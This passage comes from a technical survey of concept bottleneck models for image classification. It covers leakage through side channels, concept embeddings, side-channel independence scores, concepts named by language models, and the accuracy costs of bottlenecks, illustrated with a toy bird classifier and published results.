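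But comparing only the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of small ones. The two models predict the same 22 concepts about equally well, yet the hybrid classifies 26 more photographs in every hundred correctly. Most of that difference must come from the unnamed units, so they determine whether the answer is right for roughly a quarter of the photographs, and the list of top concepts doesn't show this.

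Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, so a partial explanation with better accuracy is preferable. This confuses explaining a bird's true species with explaining the model's output. A set of 22 concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species if the deciding feature is missing. But a hard model's output depends only on its concept values, so they explain it completely, even when it is wrong. A doctor who has to justify a decision from the listed concepts can do that with the hard model, and can see when the concepts are not enough to decide. The hybrid gives her better answers more often, but some of the reasons for them are not named concepts.

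## Side channels and concept embeddings for incomplete concept sets

The case for keeping some leakage rests on the premise that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A concept set is complete for a task if, once the true concept values c are known, the input x gives no further information about the answer y, that is, if I(y; x | c) = 0.

Suppose the toy classifier includes the raven and all four species are equally common. A photograph identifies the species, so it provides 2 bits of information about the label. The three concepts identify the oystercatcher and the tern but don't distinguish the crow from the raven, so they provide only 1.5 bits, and I(y; x | c) is 0.5 bits. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75. With hard concepts and perfect concept predictions, no label predictor can be right on more than 75% of the photographs.

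Completeness depends on the task. The same three concepts are complete for the question "does this bird belong to the crow family?"

Adding a concept such as "throat is shaggy" would fix the toy classifier, but somebody has to know which concept is missing and label it. Researchers have mostly tried other approaches, such as adding a side channel beside the named concepts or keeping one slot per concept but widening each slot from a single number to a vector.

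### A residual beside the bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a backbone that somebody has already trained. Let h be the vector it computes from an image. For each concept j they collect 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and take the vector vⱼ perpendicular to its boundary. The concept value is

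ĉⱼ = (h · vⱼ) / ‖vⱼ‖²

which measures how far h extends in the direction vⱼ. The example images can come from another dataset, so the training images need no concept labels. A sparse linear label predictor f then learns the task from these values alone.

So far this is a strict bottleneck. To recover what it loses, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the concept vectors and f, and fit a second linear predictor r directly on h:

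r minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĉᵢ) + r(hᵢ), yᵢ)

They call r the residual predictor because it learns to correct f's errors. In the toy classifier, f would give a crow and a raven equal totals, and r could add a point to "raven" when h encodes a shaggy throat. Because f stays fixed, a user can drop r at any time and see the prediction from the concepts alone.

The table compares the original network, the strict version and the version with the residual. The CIFAR and bird figures are accuracies, the COCO figures are mean average precision, and the skin-lesion figures are AUCs.

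| Dataset | Concepts | Original | Strict | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB birds | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the strict version as comparable to the original everywhere except CIFAR-100, which overstates the results on CIFAR-10 and ISIC. The residual closes most of each gap, but this is almost inevitable. Both f(ĉ) and r(h) are linear in h, so r could cancel the concepts' contribution entirely and reproduce the original network's last layer. The recovered accuracy is therefore evidence about the backbone, not the concepts.

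How often the residual decides the answer matters more. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy from 52% to 68%, so it must change at least 16% of the answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly changes answers when the concept-based prediction is uncertain, and that these changes correct mistakes. But whenever it changes an answer, the concepts favour a different class from the model's output, so the concept weights can't explain that output.

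### Editing a concept when the residual stays put

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how the residual affects corrections to the whole model. In ten scenarios, the training pictures of one class contained a misleading feature, such as a dog in every picture of a table, that was absent from the test pictures. In the table example, they set the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Accuracy on the affected class rose by 9.3 points in the strict model and by 5.8 points in the model with the residual. They attribute the smaller gain to information about the misleading feature that remains in the residual, which the edit doesn't change.

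This fits how the model works, but the evidence is limited. Each class had only 50 test images per scenario. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar test, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it.

The same difficulty affects corrections of a single prediction. Recall the oystercatcher photographed in glare, with concept totals of 3.0 for the tern and 2.0 for the oystercatcher. The glare also affects h, so suppose the residual adds 2.5 to the tern's score. When the birdwatcher corrects "wing is black" to 1, the concept totals become 0.6 and 2.8, as before. But the correction doesn't change the residual, which still reflects how the wing looked in the glare, so the model still predicts tern, by 3.1 to 2.8.

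### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, leave out the separate path and give each concept more room. For concept i, two small layers turn h into a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, each with m numbers:

c⁺ᵢ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺)

c⁻ᵢ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻)

where a is a function that shrinks negative numbers and leaves positive ones alone. A scoring function, shared by all the concepts, reads both vectors and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

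ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢc⁺ᵢ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)c⁻ᵢ

Finally, it joins the k mixed vectors end to end and passes them to a linear label predictor. On the bird dataset, m was 16, so the label predictor received 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The model is trained jointly, with one loss on the answer and another on the probabilities p̂ᵢ.

Suppose m = 2 and the photograph in glare produces a present vector of (4, 1), an absent vector of (0, 2) and a probability of 0.2 for "wing is black". The mixture is 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 1.8). When the birdwatcher sets the probability to 1, the label predictor receives (4, 1) instead. Both the original mixture and its replacement depend on the photograph.

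To teach the label predictor to respond to such swaps as well, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a training method they call RandInt, which replaces each predicted probability with the true label with probability 0.25, independently for each concept. When the true label is 1, the absent vector gets a weight of zero, so errors in the final answer adjust only the present vector. Models trained without RandInt responded less to corrections. Raising the replacement probability lowers accuracy slightly, and the benefit levels off around 0.25.

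RandInt resembles L_int, the task loss when every concept is set to its true value, and Espinosa Zarlenga later treated it as an implicit version of that term. In ordinary bottlenecks, RandInt improved corrections slightly on the bird dataset but hurt when the concept set was incomplete. An ordinary bottleneck has nowhere else to encode the missing information, so random replacement may just teach the label predictor to rely less on each concept.

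### Accuracy and corrections in the 2022 tests

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on three synthetic tasks and two sets of photographs. In XOR, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. In Trigonometry, the relevant concepts are whether each of two random numbers is positive, and the answer is whether their sum is positive. In Dot, the concepts are whether each of two random arrows points broadly the same way as a fixed arrow, and the answer is whether the two random arrows point broadly the same way as each other. The photograph sets are CUB, which shows birds, and CelebA, which shows celebrity faces labeled with yes-or-no attributes. For CelebA, eight attributes define 256 classes, but the model gets only six of them as concepts, so even correct values for all six leave four possible classes.

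The second column below follows from these definitions and gives the best expected accuracy that any label predictor could achieve from the true concepts. The other columns give measured accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The hybrid model is a bottleneck with enough unnamed units to match the size of the concept embedding model.

| Task | Ceiling from true concepts | No concepts | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Concept embeddings |
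|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 75 | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 75 | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 100 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 25 or more | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Concept embeddings outperform ordinary bottlenecks for more than one reason. On XOR the concept set is complete, and the hard and soft models fail because their label predictor is linear. The concept sets for Trigonometry and Dot are incomplete, so any model that scores far above 75% must be using information that the true concepts lack. The soft bottleneck scores that high on Trigonometry because a logit can also encode a number's size. On the bird data, concept embeddings scored four points higher than the soft bottleneck and about four points higher than the network without concepts, although the 95%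 intervals for concept embeddings and the soft bottleneck overlap slightly. On CelebA, concept embeddings did no better than the hybrid.

When a program corrected the concepts, the hybrid's accuracy barely changed, but the concept embedding model's accuracy rose, and on CelebA it ended well above that of every ordinary bottleneck. On the bird dataset, where the concept set is complete, jointly and independently trained soft bottlenecks gained more from correct values than the concept embedding model did. Those soft bottlenecks lost accuracy quickly when the program entered wrong values, whereas the concept embedding model lost little from a few mistakes.

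Side channels don't always prevent correction. Espinosa Zarlenga later found that hybrids with only a few unnamed units responded to correction about as well as independently trained bottlenecks, unlike the 500-unit hybrid.

### What a vector labelled "wing is black" can hold

Suppose the present vector for "wing is black" is (4, 1) for crows and (4, 3) for ravens. The probability is 1 for both, and the label predictor can use the second number to distinguish the species. Setting the probability to 1 doesn't change either vector, so the correction doesn't make the model misclassify crows as ravens, as it did in the leaky single-value model. The model responds better to corrections because they can't overwrite the extra information. But someone who reads "wing is black, 100%" still can't tell why the model predicted "raven".

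Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the answer in their model depends completely on the concepts, since the concept labels supervise the whole vector. But the concept loss penalises only errors in p̂ᵢ, not anything else the vector carries, as Almudévar and colleagues argued about single values. Each concept's vector has sixteen numbers, which is enough to store which of 200 species the input belongs to.

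Some of the 2022 evidence suggests that a vector named after one concept also stores information about a bird's species. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two clusters, which contained smaller clusters of birds of the same species. The nearest neighbours of a bird's vector also tended to belong to its species. The researchers present this as a sign of richer meaning.

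Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a model with 28 of the 112 bird concepts and then fitted linear probes to its vectors to predict the other 84. The probes were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. They conclude that the vectors are more interpretable and would be useful for other tasks. But the result can also be read as a flaw, because the vectors were not supposed to encode the other 84 concepts, and on CUB anything that encodes the species encodes all of them.

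Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure interpretability with the concept alignment score. It groups the test images by their vectors for one concept, checks how uniform the true concept labels are within each group, and averages over concepts and over different numbers of groups. On the bird images, concept embeddings scored 86.1, hybrids 83.2 and soft bottlenecks 80.8, while an ordinary network with no concept training scored 82.1. They suggest that the ordinary network scored this high because some concepts occur mainly in particular species, so sorting birds by species also sorts them by concept. A high score doesn't limit how much extra information the vector can contain.

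The tolerance for wrong corrections can also be read in two ways. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the "incorrect" vector carries useful information about the task. This protects a user who makes a mistake. It also implies that the model can keep its answer when a user sets a wing concept to the wrong value, because the answer depends partly on other information in the vector.

### Measuring how much comes through the side channel

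The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as interpretable by design if changing its interpretable parts directly changes its output. It includes models with side channels, which it describes as giving up some fidelity for capability. A model passes this test even if its concepts have only a small influence on the output. The same issue arises in language models such as Steerling-8B, which has unnamed units beside its named concepts.

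Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a graded measure. They write every such model in one form, with z for whatever passes through the side channel:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. In a model with a residual, z is the residual's contribution. In a concept embedding model, z is the full set of present and absent vectors, and the concept probabilities only determine how to mix them. Debot and Marra therefore treat concept embeddings as a side channel too.

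Replacing p(z | x) with p(z), its average over the training images, switches off the side channel because z no longer depends on the input image. This is called bottleneck mode. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer in bottleneck mode as in normal use.

Suppose the four-species classifier predicts its concepts perfectly and uses z only to separate crows from ravens. In bottleneck mode it gives the same answer for both, so a quarter of its answers change and the SIS is 75%. Adding "throat is shaggy" makes the concept set complete, but suppose the label predictor ignores the concepts and reads the species from z. In bottleneck mode it then gives one answer for every photograph, which matches its normal answer a quarter of the time. The SIS is 25% although the completeness score is 1, because completeness depends on the concept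 set and not on how a particular model uses it.

The score needs a baseline. If 80% of the right answers are "yes", a model that gets everything from z will always answer "yes" in bottleneck mode, and its SIS will be about 80% without using the concepts. Estimating SIS precisely also takes a fair number of test inputs. Debot and Marra say that a measured 60% on 1,000 inputs has a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the bound they cite gives roughly 56% to 64%.

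### Training models to rely on it less

The same comparison can serve as a penalty. Debot and Marra add to the training loss

β · D(p(y | x), p̄(y | x))

where p̄ is the prediction in bottleneck mode, D measures how far apart the two predictions are, and β sets the price of using the side channel. They tested this on CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient for the task, and on MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits and the concepts are sufficient.

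Without the penalty, the most accurate models had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition when the label predictor was a neural network that could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from using a side channel it doesn't need. With the penalty, these flexible models kept high accuracy and nearly stopped using the side channel.

On MNIST-Addition, models with simple label predictors were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and inaccurate. A linear predictor cannot combine the concepts in the required way, which is also why the plain bottlenecks failed on XOR. The side channel therefore supplies the combinations, such as "the first concept but not the second". A readable label predictor can thus make a model less transparent overall, by pushing the difficult part of the computation into units without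 names.

On CelebA, a linear model predicting "young" was 84.9% accurate without the penalty and 84.8% accurate with it. Many of the model's ten largest weights belonged to unnamed units without the penalty, while the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair once it was added. The penalised models also responded more to corrections.

Debot and Marra compared their penalty with two techniques that encourage a model to use its concepts, one of them a form of dropout from Kalampalikis and colleagues. Both raised the SIS less than the penalty did. A model can use its concepts heavily and still depend on the side channel for the rest of its prediction. Removing concept information from the side channel doesn't necessarily prevent this dependence either, because a channel with no information about "wing is black" can still determine whether the model predicts crow or raven.

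Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reject unnamed units, arguing that they undermine interpretability. To narrow the accuracy gap, they first train a linear classifier directly on the backbone's vector, then train the bottleneck's label predictor both to imitate that classifier's outputs and to get the answers right. This method, called distillation, adds no side channel, so no information bypasses corrections to the concepts. But it can't add information to the concept values, which are already fixed at that stage. If crows and ravens had identical values, the label predictor still couldn't tell them apart. Any accuracy distillation gains beyond what the true concepts allow must come from leakage in the soft values.

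## Concepts named by language models instead of human annotators

Side channels and distillation both leave the concept set unchanged, and extending it by hand is expensive. Even the small CUB dataset required about 3.7 million concept labels from online workers. ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, has about 1.3 million training images. The first bottleneck model for ImageNet used 4,505 concepts, so labeling every image for every concept would take nearly six billion labels. At the roughly four cents per confirmed label that Kumar and colleagues paid in 2009, those labels would cost over $200 million.

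Since 2022, researchers have used pretrained models in place of human annotators. A language model writes the list of concepts, and a model trained on images and text identifies which images show them.

### Label-free models

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) convert an existing backbone into a bottleneck model without concept labels, though they still need the correct class of each training image.

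They begin with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For each class, they ask it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this produced 177 phrases. They then delete

- phrases longer than 30 characters
- phrases that nearly repeat a class name, because "this is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing
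- phrases that nearly repeat another concept
- concepts that no training image seems to show
- concepts that the finished layer cannot reproduce well enough.

These filters are meant to keep the model small and readable. In a test on ImageNet, they cut the number of phrases from 9,087 to 4,380. They hardly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a model was 86.6% accurate with no filters and 86.3% with all of them.

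The last two filters depend on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. CLIP can therefore score how well almost any phrase fits any image. For image xᵢ and phrase tⱼ, the score is the dot product

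Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ)

where E_I is the image network and E_T the text network.

This score is not a probability. To use invented numbers, "a black wing" might score 0.27 with a photograph of a crow and 0.22 with a photograph of a tern, while "a red bill" scores 0.25 with the crow, but that does not mean the crow probably has a red bill. The scores are useful for comparing different images on the same phrase, so Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each concept's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images.

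Next they add a linear layer to the backbone, with one unit per concept, and train it to reproduce CLIP's scores. Let qⱼ be the list of values that unit j gives to all the training images, and pⱼ the list of CLIP's scores for concept j, both standardised. Training raises the similarity

simⱼ = (qⱼ³ · pⱼ³) / (‖qⱼ³‖ ‖pⱼ³‖)

where the cube applies to each value separately. The similarity is 1 when the two lists agree perfectly. Cubing gives the clearest examples the most influence. An image three standard deviations above average on both lists adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the numerator, and an image one standard deviation above average adds 1. Oikarinen and colleagues drop every concept whose similarity on validation images stays below 0.45.

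That cut-off measures how well the unit agrees with CLIP, which may itself be wrong about the image. If CLIP gave every dark bird a high score for "a black wing", whatever the colour of its wings, the unit would learn to do the same and pass the filter. CLIP's scores also make leakage easier. Human labels give a crow and a raven the same target for "wing is black", but CLIP's continuous scores may well differ between the two species, in which case the training target itself contains information about the species.

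Finally, a linear label predictor learns the classes from the concept values. During training, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The table gives their 2023 accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Original network | Original with a sparse last layer | Label-free model |
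|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| CUB birds | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

The label-free models were about two points less accurate than the sparse networks on the bird dataset and ImageNet, although "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" concludes from this comparison that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. The label-free models were also 2.4 to 5 points less accurate than the original networks on every dataset. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first bottleneck model on ImageNet, and the full procedure took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor.

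The resulting model is also easy to inspect. When the ImageNet model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, the explanation showed a high value for the concept "a hat", and setting that value to zero corrected the prediction. Changing ten weights in the last layer corrected the predictions for 38 validation images but made 17 others wrong.

### Choosing from a longer list

LaBo, the method in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang et al., 2023), also combines GPT-3 with CLIP but chooses its concepts differently. The label-free filters remove poor candidates but leave it to the sparse label predictor to determine which of the remaining concepts distinguish the classes. LaBo searches a large pool of GPT-3's sentences for a subset that scores well on both discriminability and diversity.

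Their scoring function is submodular, so a new concept adds less as the set covers more. In the toy bird classifier, "has two legs" would be useless because it fits every species equally well. Once the set contains "wing is black", "dark flight feathers" would add little, and "bill is red" would add more. CLIP's scores then serve directly as the concept values, without an extra layer trained to imitate them.

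Yang et al. tested LaBo on 11 datasets. With one training image per class, it was 11.7% more accurate than a linear probe trained to predict the classes, and with more data the two were comparable. This may be because GPT-3's general knowledge about the classes makes up for missing examples, and so helps less as the number of examples grows.

Both methods share CLIP's weaknesses. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using theirs in specialised fields such as medicine when human labels exist, because CLIP may perform poorly there. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the approach to chest X-rays by replacing CLIP with a version trained on medical images and GPT-3 with GPT-4o. It converts each concept's scores to 0s and 1s by sorting the images into two clusters. Because this always produces two groups, every concept that passes the filters is marked as present in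 some X-rays, even if none of them shows it.

### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

A language model that works from class names can also list properties that no image shows. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists examples for skin lesions, such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". An alternative is to first find out what a network already distinguishes, then look for names.

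Discover-then-name models, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, find concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder's features, computed from CLIP's image vectors, become the concept layer. Each feature takes its name from the vocabulary entry whose CLIP text vector is closest to the feature's direction. Nobody has to write a concept list for the task, and the same features can serve many tasks.

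The nearest phrase can be a poor name, though. In one of De Santis and colleagues' comparisons, the model correctly recognised a bridegroom because of "bridal", "couple" and "bejing". In another, its two main reasons for diagnosing a melanoma were "magnesium" and "ted". These examples may not be typical, because De Santis and colleagues chose them to show the advantages of their own method. The design also works only with a CLIP backbone.

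Their method, developed at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, starts from any trained image classifier and proceeds as follows:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and discard features that almost never become active.
2. For each remaining feature, they show GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not. Half of the latter are chosen to look similar to the active ones. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, with instructions not to use class names.
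3. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, in grids of 25.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear label predictor learns the classes from that layer.

They trained new units on labels for the named concepts instead of using the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck, which would have required no labelling, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. A unit trained this way should match its name better. However, it is less closely tied to the original network, because it learns from GPT-4.1's labels and not from the feature. The model's explanations therefore describe the new bottleneck model and at best approximate how the original classifier works.

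Labelling cost $0.14 per concept, and naming cost $0.02. Labelling the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $370 but covered only about 2.6 million image-concept pairs.

### What "five concepts" means

To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues control the number of contributing concepts. They take the absolute value of each concept's contribution to a class (its value times its weight) and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. They average this count over all images and classes.

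For a photograph of a great grey shrike, for example, the largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for "gray body with white underparts", 1.60 for "white wingbars on gray wings", 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for a light grey body with black wings. The other 273 concepts added about zero in total. If each is treated as zero, the first three concepts make up 94% of the total and the fourth raises this to 97%, so the count is four.

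The method uses an average of five concepts per prediction, so individual predictions can use more, although MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, described five as the limit for each prediction. The average also includes the classes that the model did not choose. In the bird model, 271 of the 278 concepts still had a nonzero weight for some species.

The table compares accuracy in percent when each method uses five contributing concepts on average. The skin-lesion images belong to seven classes.

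| Model | CUB birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| De Santis and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| De Santis and colleagues, with an open model | 71.40 | 67.33 | 56.76 |
| Label-free | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-name | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |

The new method was three to seven points less accurate than the original classifiers, and De Santis told MIT News that uninterpretable models still outperform it. The limit of five concepts also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the label-free model was 71.09% accurate on the bird dataset and the new method 74.18%. The discover-then-name figures come from a different backbone, so comparing them with the others does not isolate the effect of the naming procedure.

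The results depend heavily on the model that writes the names and labels. For the third row, De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, whose weights are public. InternVL3.5 tended to give different features similar, generic names, so more features merged. The ImageNet model ended up with 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648, and its accuracy fell by 15 points. De Santis and colleagues also concede that leakage remains, because the method scores well above chance even with random words as concept names.

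### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed list of concepts and replaces concept values with written descriptions. An off-the-shelf image-language model, prompted to describe colours, shapes, textures and parts, writes five captions for each image (three for ImageNet). A program then replaces class names and terms for broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a pretrained text network, learns to predict the class from each caption, and the model averages its scores over the captions.

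The concepts emerge at the end. To measure how much a phrase such as "bright red bill" matters, Cagliyan and colleagues delete it from the caption and record the drop in the correct class's score z:

Δ = max(0, z(caption) − z(caption without the phrase))

They then group similar phrases within each class and rank the groups by their total drop. The phrases come from descriptions of actual images, unlike GPT-3's lists. Cagliyan and colleagues point out that LaBo's concepts for a bird can include where it breeds, which nobody can check in a photograph.

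The caption model scored 76.9% on the bird species, 73.9% on ImageNet and 84.2% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. Cagliyan and colleagues list five other bottleneck designs that scored between 94% and 99% on the flowers, but they caution that the designs use different backbones, which limits direct comparison.

They call the design "leakage-free" by construction, because the classifier sees only text and cannot influence how the captioning model writes. This rules out the kind of leakage that joint training encourages, but Mahinpei and colleagues' sequentially trained models leaked too. A captioning model that recognises an oystercatcher might mention a red bill even when the bill is hidden, or might tend to use certain words for certain species. Removing the species' name would not remove those clues. The second step is also harder to interpret, because RoBERTa is a neural network with over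 a hundred million weights instead of a table of concept weights.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested corrections on the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each of three datasets. They added the top-ranked concept for each image's true class to its caption and ran the classifier again. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on the flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on the birds.

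These gains don't show that a person could correct the model. Choosing the phrase requires knowing the correct species, and the phrase ranks first because it raises that species' score. A birdwatcher correcting a caption knows what she can see but may not know the species. The test also didn't check whether the added phrase was true of the particular photograph. The results do show that the classifier responds to the words, although even with this hint it misclassified 44.5% of the birds.

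### Whether the machine labels are right

Several reported scores for machine-generated concepts depend on the output of language models. Cagliyan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase fits its class, and it answered yes for 92% of them. This tests whether a phrase is plausible for a species, but not whether it is true of an image. De Santis and colleagues report an average concept AUC of 0.90 for their bird model, but GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels. They acknowledge that the score shows only that the concepts are learnable and consistent with those labels.

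In a test on CUB with 293 of the original bird attributes and 25 photographs for each, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when it had only the concept's name, and 69.5% when it also saw 25 example images. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid raised agreement to 74.0%, but would increase the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. In a related test, GPT-4.1 wrongly marked a concept as present in about 20% of the photographs that lacked it.

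The human labels are too noisy for 100% to be a realistic target. But absent attributes far outnumber present ones, so if the 25 photographs were a random sample, a labeller that always answered "absent" would probably have scored higher than GPT-4.1.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, which found that models trained on machine-made labels can learn substantially worse concepts than ordinary bottleneck models on several measures, including concept accuracy. The 2026 paper measures the gap on four datasets that have expert labels. Every model received the dataset's own concepts, so the experiments test how images are labelled, not how concept lists are written.

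The table gives the average AUC of the predicted concepts, where an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. VLG-CBM is a later design in which an object detector labels the images. In the Derma dataset of skin lesions, the concepts are seven types of lesion and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA faces | Derma | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for all images | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
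| Expert labels for 340 images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Label-free | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Hybrid, with 340 labelled images | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On three of the four datasets, an ordinary bottleneck trained on only 340 human-labelled images learned better concepts than any of the machine-labelled models. The exception is VLG-CBM on the bird dataset, CUB, whose class-level labels suit a method that normally assigns concepts to classes before labelling any images. The comparison somewhat favours the human-labelled models, because their training and test labels come from the same annotators and follow the same conventions.

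Debole and colleagues' task scores, measured by F1, did not reflect these differences. In predicting gender on CelebA, the label-free model scored 0.99 and the fully expert-labelled one 0.96, although their concept AUCs were 0.68 and 0.93. On the birds, the label-free model predicted concepts slightly worse than chance but scored 0.67 on species, against 0.69 for the expert-labelled model. Its concept values evidently contained information about the species that had little to do with the concepts' names. On Derma, however, the label-free model's task score was also lower (0.51 against 0.68), as Oikarinen and colleagues' warning about medical images would suggest.

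Unreliable concept scores also make a model hard to correct. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chat-CBM* that CLIP gives noisy scores to so many concepts that users can hardly find the ones worth changing. Their design instead gives a language model the names of the ten highest-scoring concepts, and a user can correct the model by typing a sentence.

The hybrid in the last row of the table is Debole and colleagues' own proposal. Experts label a small number of images, and a separate statistical model for each concept, called a Gaussian process, predicts the concept in a new image from labelled images with similar CLIP vectors. The model also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, so the experts can be asked about the most uncertain concepts. LaBo also uses CLIP image vectors but matches them to phrases, and its AUC on the birds was 0.66, compared with the hybrid's 0.92. CLIP's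 image vectors therefore contain much of the information a concept predictor needs, and matching them to phrases loses it. The hybrid did less well on the CelebA faces, where its AUC with 340 labelled images was 0.82. This was almost the same as the AUC of an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images, and well below the 0.93 that came from labelling all the training images.

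## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

A bottleneck model usually classifies less accurately than the same backbone without the concept layer. Published gaps range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 20 points. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because leakage can recover accuracy lost by using the named concepts.

### Three separate costs

A strict bottleneck can lose accuracy because the concept set lacks information the task needs, because the label predictor is too simple to predict the label even from correct concepts, or because the concept predictor gets concepts wrong. Each loss is the difference between two accuracies.

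| Cost | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A classifier trained directly on the backbone's vector h | The most flexible label predictor, trained on true concepts |
| Limits on the label predictor | The most flexible label predictor, trained on true concepts | The model's own kind of label predictor, trained on true concepts |
| Concept errors | The model's own kind of label predictor, trained on true concepts | The finished bottleneck model |

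The three differences add up to the whole accuracy gap between backbone and bottleneck. In the four-species example, the three concepts allow at most 75% accuracy because they don't distinguish crows from ravens, and a linear label predictor reaches that figure. Suppose a classifier on h is right on 96% of photographs and the finished model, which passes on hard concepts, scores 70%. Of the 26-point gap, 21 points come from the concept set, none from the label predictor and 5 from concept errors.

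With soft concepts, the same model might leak information that separates crows from ravens and score 94%. The last difference is then −19 points and the total gap shrinks to 2 points, although the concept set is as incomplete as before. Comparing only the 94% with the 96% would wrongly suggest that three concepts are nearly enough to distinguish four species.

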